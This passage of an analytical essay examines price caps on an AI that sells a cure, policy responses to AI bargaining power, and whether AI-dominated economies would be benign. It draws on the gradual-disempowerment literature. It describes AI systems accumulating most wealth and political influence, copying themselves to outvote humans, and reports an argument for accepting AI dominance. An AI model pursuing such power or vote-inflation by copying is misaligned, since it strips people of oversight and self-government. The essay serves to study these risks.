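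Litigation may have more effect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, egg sellers faced many lawsuits for price gouging. In *Food retailer response to price gouging litigation*, Scheitrum, Schaefer and Saitone found that major grocery chains responded by announcing price freezes, and that the change in their behaviour outlasted many of the cases.

Dinerstein and colleagues show that a price cap can increase supply when a shop has some control over its price, although economists usually warn that caps cause shortages. In their example, a shop has 10 flashlights in stock, each costing it $2, and getting a large new delivery would cost $60. Customers want 50 − 3p flashlights at a price of p dollars.

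| Price rule | What the shop does | Flashlights sold | Price | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Sells its stock | 10 | $13.33 | $113 |
| Cap of $8 | Orders a delivery | 26 | $8 | $96 |
| Cap of $3 | Sells its stock | 10 | $3 | $10 |

Without a cap, the shop does better by selling its 10 flashlights at a high price than by ordering more, which would bring in at most $101. A cap of $8 reduces the profit from selling the existing stock to $60, so the shop does better by paying for a delivery and selling 26. With a cap of $3, sales wouldn't cover the cost of the delivery, so the shop has only 10 flashlights for customers who want 41.

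It is still uncertain which of these effects is more common, because the draft's model has not yet been estimated from real data. Lucas, Nath and colleagues, who include three of the same economists, compared chains with different national pricing policies. Higher prices went with more sales and fewer empty shelves, but seemed to reduce purchases more among people on low incomes than among others. An enforced cap might therefore leave fewer goods on the shelves but make more of them affordable to the poor.

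### When the seller has almost no costs

An AI that can provide a treatment for $10 does not need $150,000 to make another sale worthwhile. The main argument for letting prices rise after a storm, that higher prices pay for more supplies, therefore does not justify that price. Suppose 1,000 patients need the cure, and 400 of them can pay $150,000 but the rest can pay only $20,000. If the AI must charge everyone the same price, it makes about $60 million at the higher price and about $20 million at the lower one. It will choose the higher price, and 600 patients will die. If the law caps the price at $20,000, the AI will treat all 1,000, because it still makes $19,990 on each of them.

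If the AI could charge each patient what she can afford, it would treat everyone even without a cap. The cap would then save no lives, but it would leave the 400 richer patients with $130,000 more each.

At $20,000 a patient, the AI could not recover research costs of $30 million. The government could instead pay it $30 million for a successful discovery and cap the price near $10. This would cost taxpayers $30,000 per patient, but no patient's treatment would depend on her savings.

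A high price may still be useful if computing power is scarce. Suppose the AI has to design each treatment for a particular patient and has only enough computing power to design 400 in time. It cannot save all 1,000 patients at any price. If it charges $150,000, it saves the 400 who can pay, whereas a $20,000 cap with a lottery for treatment gives everyone a 40% chance.

Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, offer a way to compare these policies in a competitive market. They define price gouging as a situation where total welfare would increase if the price fell below the level at which supply equals demand. An extra dollar counts for more if it goes to someone with less money. If the sellers who remain share out the goods by lottery, price gouging occurs when

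q(s − b) + (e/p)G < 0

Here q is the quantity sold and p is the price. An extra dollar is worth s to the average seller and b to the average buyer. G is the buyers' total welfare gain from their purchases, and e is the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand, which measure how strongly sellers and buyers react to the price. The first term is negative when buyers need money more than sellers do. The second is the buyers' loss from the shortage that a lower price creates.

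Suppose 100 families buy generators for $1,000 each after a storm, and a dollar does a buyer twice as much good as it does a seller. Cutting the price by $1 moves $100 from the sellers to the buyers. If supply is fixed and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the cut also reduces each family's chance of getting a generator by 0.05 percentage points. The cut increases welfare if the average family values its generator at less than $1,000 above the price. If the elasticity of supply is 1 instead, each $1 cut creates three times the shortage, and the limit falls to about $333 above the price.

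Price gouging in this sense is most likely when a sudden shortage hits something essential, many buyers are poor, and sellers cannot quickly supply more. It does not happen in a competitive market that has had time to adjust, because sellers would stop selling at any price below their costs. If every buyer needs the good equally, allocating it by lottery does not reduce total welfare, so a lottery is attractive for equally sick patients who need scarce treatments. It would be a bad way to allocate computing power in general, since someone who wants an afternoon's entertainment could win it instead of someone who needs it to run a hospital.

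Kominers and Dworczak note that a badly designed price cap can hurt the poor, and they do not claim that a cap is always the best response to price gouging. Their model considers only a single moment, so it leaves out research. The AI that sells the cure is a monopolist and may be keeping the price high by treating fewer patients than it could, which is a simpler argument for a cap.

### Five responses compared

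Besides setting minimum or maximum prices, governments and sellers could try joint bargaining, taxes on AI profits, public shares in AI companies, or an unconditional income. The table applies each to the lease and the cure.

| Response | The lease | The cure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rent of $300 million; price cap of $20,000 | The town gains $299 million a year if the AI stays | The patient saves $130,000 if the AI still sells |
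| 50 towns agree to charge $300 million and share it | Each town gains about $6 million a year if none undercuts | No change |
| 50% tax on AI profits | The rent is unchanged; the government gets about $499 million a year | The price is unchanged; the government gets about $75,000 |
| The public owns half of the AI company | The rent is unchanged; the public's share is about $499 million a year | The price is unchanged; the public's share is about $75,000 |
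| Unconditional income of $20,000 a year | Little change in the rent | The patient may have to pay more |

**Minimum terms** give the money to the person who got the bad deal. The main objection is that the government has to know roughly how much surplus there is. Suppose the AI gives up the equivalent of 5 reports per design to deal with the human designer. Since it gives up 10 reports to make a design itself, the most it will pay her is 5. A minimum of 4 would nearly double her pay from 2.1 reports, but with a minimum of 6 she would lose the job. The government could instead require the AI to pay a fixed percentage of its gain, but the AI would know that gain much better than any inspector. Kominers and Dworczak suggest that well-designed price caps could take effect automatically in an emergency, to stop a sudden shortage from making poor people even worse off. Such caps would suit a temporary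 shortage of medicine better than a lease that lasts for decades.

**Joint bargaining** lets sellers find the right price themselves, so the government doesn't need to know it. It would help the translators, who each accept $100 but lose $1,000 when everyone sells, because together they would refuse any offer below $1,000 each. Creative Commons has a related aim when it asks that the communities behind shared data set the rules for using it. The main objection is that each seller gains by breaking the agreement. If 50 towns agree to charge $300 million and share the proceeds, each gets about $6 million, but a town that secretly offered its land for $290 million could keep $289 million. The agreement would need legal force and would have to include every town with suitable land. It wouldn't benefit people who have nothing to sell.

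**Taxes on AI profits** can reach those people. If a tax takes half of the AI's $998.9 million gain from the lease, the AI still keeps about $499 million, so it signs unless it has a better site. Vincent's proposal to tax companies for using shared data would spread the money widely in this way. But the town still gets only $1.1 million in rent, so a tax compensates people for an unequal economy without making the lease fair. The main practical objection is that the AI can move its profits to a country with lower taxes. If another country taxed profits at 10%, the AI would keep $540 million from a site there that earned only $600 million, which is more than it would keep at home. As with the minimum rent, a high tax in one place works best on an AI that needs something only that place has.

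**Public shares in AI companies** would give people a lasting claim on profits. Senator Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the big AI companies would give it half of whatever they paid out, even if wages fell to almost nothing. The main objection is that if the public buys the shares at the market price, it pays in advance for the profits. At a 5% return, shares that bring in $499 million a year would cost about $10 billion. If the public takes the shares without paying, investors will be more reluctant to finance the next company.

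Public ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest. Raising the town's rent by $100 million would reduce the public's share of the profits by $50 million. Most voters live in other towns, so a government that relied on these dividends might prefer the rent to stay low.

**An unconditional income** is the purest form of Wood's redistribution. Equal Right's proposed AI Commons Fund would pay for one out of the returns from AI. The income would keep the designer out of poverty and let her refuse a bad offer while she waits for a better one. But she may not get a better offer if the AI is the only buyer and can wait even longer, or if thousands of other designers will accept 2.1 reports.

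An unconditional income could even raise the price the patient pays. If the AI charges three quarters of her savings, and she saves $20,000 from that income, it will charge her $15,000 more. Where a single seller controls something essential, an unconditional income works much better when combined with a price cap.

The usual moral objection to an unconditional income is that it also allows a kind of exploitation. The political theorist Stuart White argues that when other people take on burdens to make cooperation work, it is unfair to enjoy the benefits without being willing to contribute in proportion. Supporters reply that many people without paid jobs already contribute, for example by caring for their families. Others, such as the philosopher Philippe van Parijs, think everyone is first entitled to an equal share of scarce resources like land, and that White's principle applies only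 after people have received that share.

White's objection would be weaker if AI systems did nearly all the work, because few people would then bear the burdens he has in mind. It would still matter to anyone who had to do unpleasant work that AI could not do, and they could fairly ask for more than the basic income. If the AI systems' own interests counted, people who lived on the systems' unpaid work might be exploiting them.

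## Whether AI dominance through trade would be benign or only legal

Each year, a thousand leases on the town's terms would make the towns $100 million richer in total and the AI almost $999 billion richer. If the AI invested its gains and kept making such deals, it could eventually own most of the world's wealth without breaking a law. Every town would still have done better by signing than by refusing. But such an economy is benign only if the people living in it have good reason to welcome it, on balance and over time.

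### Richer people with a smaller share

Suppose the law has changed to let AI systems own property, and they own 10 units of wealth, which grow by 30% a year, while people own 90 units, which grow by 3%. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 121 | 138 | 47% |
| 20 | 163 | 1,900 | 8% |
| 30 | 218 | 26,200 | 0.8% |

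People never become poorer, and after 20 years they are 81% richer. But the AI systems overtake them in wealth during the tenth year, and by the end people own only about 8% of the total. They receive less than 4% of the wealth created over the 20 years.

The result comes entirely from the gap between the two growth rates, which could have an innocent cause. Wealth grows by what it earns minus what its owners spend. If people earn 3% and spend none of it, their investments are much worse than the AI systems'. But if they earn 30% and spend 90% of that, their wealth also grows by 3%, and they have 24 units to spend in the first year. In that case, they fall behind the AI systems because they spend most of their earnings while the AI systems save.

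A small change in what people own would also make a large difference. If they moved 10 of their 90 units into assets that grow by 30% a year, they would have about 2,045 units after 20 years, slightly more than the AI systems. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, Ian Turner asked whether AI systems would manage capital better than people and so end up owning all of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical response to the paper, suggests that people could have AI systems invest for them. This would work if the AI systems served their clients faithfully and the clients could buy the fastest-growing assets.

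### The case that it would be benign

A small share of a very large economy could be plenty. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so productive that 5% of its output would give everyone alive $40,000 a year and excellent health care. They calculate that this would require world output to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level.

However, people in the projection would not get $40,000 a year from their own property. Average output per person was about $11,000 in 2017, so if incomes rose by 81%, in line with human wealth, the average would be about $20,000. That is an improvement, but the more luxurious future requires the AI systems to hand over part of their wealth, or a government to tax it.

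Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a very unequal outcome can be just. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he holds that if people start with what they are entitled to and property changes hands only through just steps, such as sales and gifts, the result is also just. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer. The fans chose to pay, and everyone else still has what they had before. If the leases are just transfers in the same way as the ticket sales, the AI is entitled to its fortune.

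Nozick's argument requires more than legality. If a company built its first AI system by violating people's rights, he would want it to make amends, even if all its later trades were voluntary. His rule against taking natural resources in a way that leaves others worse off also limits later purchases. For example, nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, or buy it all. An AI that bought up all the land and energy people need to live could break this rule, even if every seller was willing. But the rule would not help the patient who needs the cure. Nozick says that a researcher who invents a treatment and sells it only on his own terms does not leave anyone worse off, because the treatment would not otherwise exist.

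The political philosopher John Rawls worried that many separate agreements, each apparently fair, could gradually destroy the conditions that fair agreements depend on. Suppose the farms around the town close during its first lease, and the people who knew how to run them move away. When the lease ends, the land would earn only $200,000 a year without the AI, down from $1 million. The AI offers $300,000 a year. The town gains $100,000 a year by accepting, as it did the first time, but it is $700,000 a year poorer than before the AI arrived.

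Nozick could reply that the town should have asked for a longer lease. A longer lease might protect one town, but no town can stop its neighbours' farms from closing. Even if he is right that nobody has acted unjustly, the townspeople have little reason to welcome their situation after the two leases.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argues that people could have good reason to accept AI dominance. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he distinguishes violent human disempowerment from the peaceful kind, in which people lose most of their relative wealth and influence but go on living and trading with AI systems. Disempowerment would not be peaceful if AI systems stole people's wealth or made the planet too hot to live on. Barnett compares people to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance as a class. Many still grew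 richer by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

Barnett adds that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy, since everyone else's interests counted too. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably have complex preferences of their own, and that it would be arbitrary to ignore these because the systems are made of silicon. If he is right, most of the 1,900 units could benefit someone. But if the AI systems have no interests that count, no one corresponds to the commoners who gained from the aristocrats' decline. Even if he is right, a person can agree that the world as a whole has improved and still ask whether she should welcome the change for her own sake.

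Whether aristocrats are the right comparison also depends on how the AI systems would get rich. A reader of Barnett's essay objected that commoners caught up with aristocrats by earning wages, which AI systems probably could not do. Someone can always make another copy of an AI system, so competition would push its pay down to about the cost of running it. Most of the new wealth would then go to the systems' owners.

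### If a few people own the AI systems

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, examines what would happen if machines could do all the work and people owned the machines. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow until something like a war interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue that he was probably wrong about the past but will be right about the future.

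Trammell and Patel say that in the past, labour and capital needed each other. A haulage firm with ten drivers gets little from an eleventh lorry. Similarly, as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited how far saving by the rich could increase inequality. A lorry that drives itself does not need a driver, so adding more lorries need not reduce what each one earns in the same way. Capital's share of income has varied between 20% and 40% in developed countries, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100% once machines no longer need workers.

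Trammell and Patel describe the consequences for inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns after full automation, Trammell and Patel think income inequality could settle at a level such as 0.95. If the rich continued to save more and earn more, it would keep rising.

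The 81% gain in the projection is therefore a poor guide to how any particular person would do. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so a gain proportional to wealth would not help them. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of an ordinary house. The town in the lease is better placed because it happens to own land that an AI needs.

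Ordinary savers may also have trouble buying the assets that grow fastest. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now, and their shares are mostly open only to founders, employees and large investors. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, and they would lose this advantage if labour were no longer needed. Trammell and Patel conclude that unless the rich became far more generous, only a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich, could prevent extreme inequality.

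Their critics question several steps in this argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the prediction about labour's share from the case for a global tax, and lists several issues that the debate tends to conflate, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear could greatly change the projection. If machines earned 30% of their value a year but lost 25% of it to wear, the AI systems' wealth would grow by only 5% a year, and people would still own 86% of the total after 20 years. A tax on capital could also hurt people who own no capital, if it discouraged investment that would have benefited them.

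The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false or even absurd. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes this criticism more specific, and gives Trammell and Patel's essay as an example. Economic models usually assume that property is secure, but property is often an entry in a database that a state or a company keeps. The entry is worth something only while somebody is willing and able to enforce it, so assuming that property will stay secure involves assumptions "about governance and power".

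This last criticism seems the most important for judging whether the economy is benign. Even if Trammell and Patel are wrong about how unequal it would become, people might still do badly if they could not defend what they owned. A very unequal economy would be less worrying if everyone had a guaranteed income and the power to keep it.

### How a smaller share could mean less power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of output. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. A government that lived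 on taxes from AI profits and used AI systems as soldiers and officials would have much less reason to do either. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise argues that labour-replacing AI would reduce society's incentive to care about people.

Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy, and favourable policy would make them richer. If each side in the projection spent 0.1% of its wealth on politics every year, people would outspend AI systems by 9 to 1 at the start, but after 20 years the AI systems would outspend people by almost 12 to 1. Political influence does not rise in exact proportion to spending. But if the AI systems wanted a law that made it harder for towns to refuse leases, they could pay for a much larger campaign than the towns could.

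Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy is rich. The projection describes the first, but it could lead to the second if the things people need are scarce. Over 20 years, total wealth in the projection grows about 21-fold, while average human savings grow by 81%. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, a woman with no land and average savings growth can afford less than a tenth of the land she could have bought at the start. She could still buy 81% more of the goods whose prices had stayed the same.

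*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the political danger real but expects power to end up with a few rich people, executives and officials rather than with AI systems. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners have no obvious reason to let the systems keep the profits, and competition does not force them to. Even if AI systems earned good wages, governments could tax those wages and give the money to people. The essay guesses that a world in which AI systems obey their owners but all humans still lose power is only about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient systems.

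This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would take power from everyone, but it would not comfort most people. If a few hundred families owned the AI systems, the rest of humanity could lose its bargaining power and influence over governments, just as it would if the AI systems owned themselves.

The owners also might not keep control. The British government does much of its work in the King's name, though he decides almost none of it. Owners who rely on AI systems for every decision might become figureheads too. But British kings lost their power partly through civil war and the threat of revolution, so their history does not show that rulers can lose power without noticing.

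In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how people would organise to stop it. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour that a sound bank is failing makes customers withdraw so much money that it does fail. Towns that expected AI dominance might refuse leases long before any AI was dominant, and voters might forbid AI systems to own land. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from such reactions, not only from the technology itself.

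He is probably right that people would not accept every step quietly. But their resistance would only make AI dominance less likely, not more benign if it happens, and serious conflict would rule out the peaceful transition Barnett has in mind. Resistance may also become less effective over time, because a strike is a weaker threat when the economy can run without workers.

This also counts against the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can wait and deal with the problem as it appears, when they will understand it better. In the projection, people still own nearly half of all wealth after ten years. After twenty, they would have much better evidence of what was happening, but they would own only 8% of the wealth and have less means to respond.

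### Gains that depend on goodwill

Suppose that after 20 years the AI systems decide to give people 5% of their wealth every year. The gift would be 95 units in the first year, more than half of everything people own. It would make people far richer than 20 years of trade had, and it would cost the AI systems only a sixth of their yearly earnings. But people would depend much more on the gift than on their own property.

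The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is not free if somebody else can interfere in her life whenever he likes, even if he never does. A slave is therefore unfree even if his master is kind and lets him do as he pleases. Vrousalis's account of domination in a trade concerns one side using its power to get the other to act, whereas for Pettit the power is a problem even if nobody uses it.

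Some of this is risk. If there is a 5% chance each year that the gift will stop, the chance that it lasts 20 years is only about 36%. But Pettit's objection would apply even if the AI systems were certain to continue, as long as they could stop whenever they chose. A town that lived on such a gift would have reason to avoid criticising the giver. Its council might never propose a higher rent, even though nobody had threatened it.

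Barnett would rely on law rather than goodwill. In the forum discussion, he compared people in an AI-dominated economy to retired people, who live on savings and pensions they could not defend by force. He pointed out that any individual is far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people are safe because the law protects them. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

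Humans trading with superior AI seem more like retired people than chimpanzees in that they already have courts and property law. The first AI systems to own anything would do so under rules that humans had written. But retired people can also vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. AI systems might have a similar reason to protect the weak, since newer systems will eventually make each of them obsolete, and a rule against robbing weaker parties would then protect them too. This would help people only if the AI systems could not agree on a rule that protected old AI systems but not people.

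In Salib and Goldstein's model, repeated trade gives an AI another reason for restraint, but only while it needs something from people. A legal right is more secure than a gift because the other side cannot simply withdraw it. The right loses this advantage if the other side controls the courts or can change the law at will.

### Four conditions for a benign economy

An AI-dominated economy would be benign only if people gained in absolute terms, their gains were secure, they received a fair share and they kept real political power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, writing before the debate about gradual disempowerment, proposed three aims for distributing the benefits of superintelligent AI that partly overlap with these conditions.

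Universal benefit means that everyone alive during the transition gets some of the gains. The argument for this is that advanced AI could endanger everyone, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it, so it would be unfair for her to share the risk and get none of the reward. Epsilon-magnanimity means achieving a wide range of aims, such as a basic income for everyone, once a tiny fraction of total resources would pay for them. These are aims that few people oppose except because of the cost, and an aim can qualify even if only a few people care about it. Continuity means keeping institutions stable and avoiding needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power.

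| Condition | Closest aim in Bostrom and colleagues | What trade alone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | Universal benefit | Make people with something to sell better off than if they refused |
| Security | Continuity, in part | Give the AI a reason for restraint while it needs people |
| A fair share | None; epsilon-magnanimity asks for much less | Raise people's share if rival AIs compete for what they sell |
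| Political power | Continuity, in part | Very little |

**Absolute gain.** Trade comes closer to meeting this condition than the others. But it cannot help a person with no property whose work is worth less than the trouble of dealing with her, and it cannot guarantee that anyone will be richer than before AI. The condition requires that each person benefit, so an average gain of 81% would not be enough. Meeting it would take something like a public income or a public stake in AI companies.

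Bostrom and colleagues would accept epsilon-magnanimity whether it came about because many different parties kept some influence over the future or because a single extremely powerful party happened to be generous. Pettit would accept only the first, because in the second case people have no protection if the powerful party changes its mind, even if they receive the same $40,000 a year. Security therefore requires courts and police that the stronger side does not control, and laws that it cannot change alone.

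A tiny fraction of a vast economy could make everyone comfortable, and Bostrom and colleagues rightly say that the difference between nothing and 0.1% may then matter more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. But a division can be unfair even if everyone is comfortable, just as the price of a yacht can be unfairly low even if the seller is rich. People who supplied the land and knowledge behind the growth, and received less than 4% of it, could reasonably complain even if they had everything they needed. A comfortable person's complaint about one lease carries little moral weight, but a small share matters more when it also determines who gets scarce land and who can pay for political campaigns.

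It is much harder to say how large a fair share would be. If AI systems' interests count as much as ours, and there are 12 systems for every person, equal shares for all would leave people with about 8% of the wealth, as in the projection. If the AI systems' interests do not count, 8% is far too little. Competition between AI systems could raise people's share without anyone settling this question, but a government might have to keep the systems from merging or fixing prices, and would have to tax them if competition was not enough.

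**Political power.** The three aims do not require people to keep governing themselves, although Bostrom and colleagues also favour a fairly wide distribution of power. They observe that most people would rather control their own lives for certain than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This supports individual rights more clearly than democracy. A person could choose her own home, work and friends but have no influence over how much land the AI systems took. She might be content for years, but she could not object if they began to take too much.

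The other conditions would last only if people kept political power, because they cannot rely on a tax, a court or a public income that somebody else can abolish. Trade can give people money to spend on politics, but in the projection it gives the AI systems far more. Limits on political spending would help as long as governments enforced them.

If each digital mind had one vote, an AI system could also gain political influence by copying itself, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. One that made ten billion copies could outvote all of humanity. Governments could deny votes to digital minds, but that would be unjust if those minds deserved votes as much as people do. Governments could also limit copying or make each copy share the original's vote. Sharing would remove the political incentive to copy, but a government would have to adopt the rule before the copies could vote on it.
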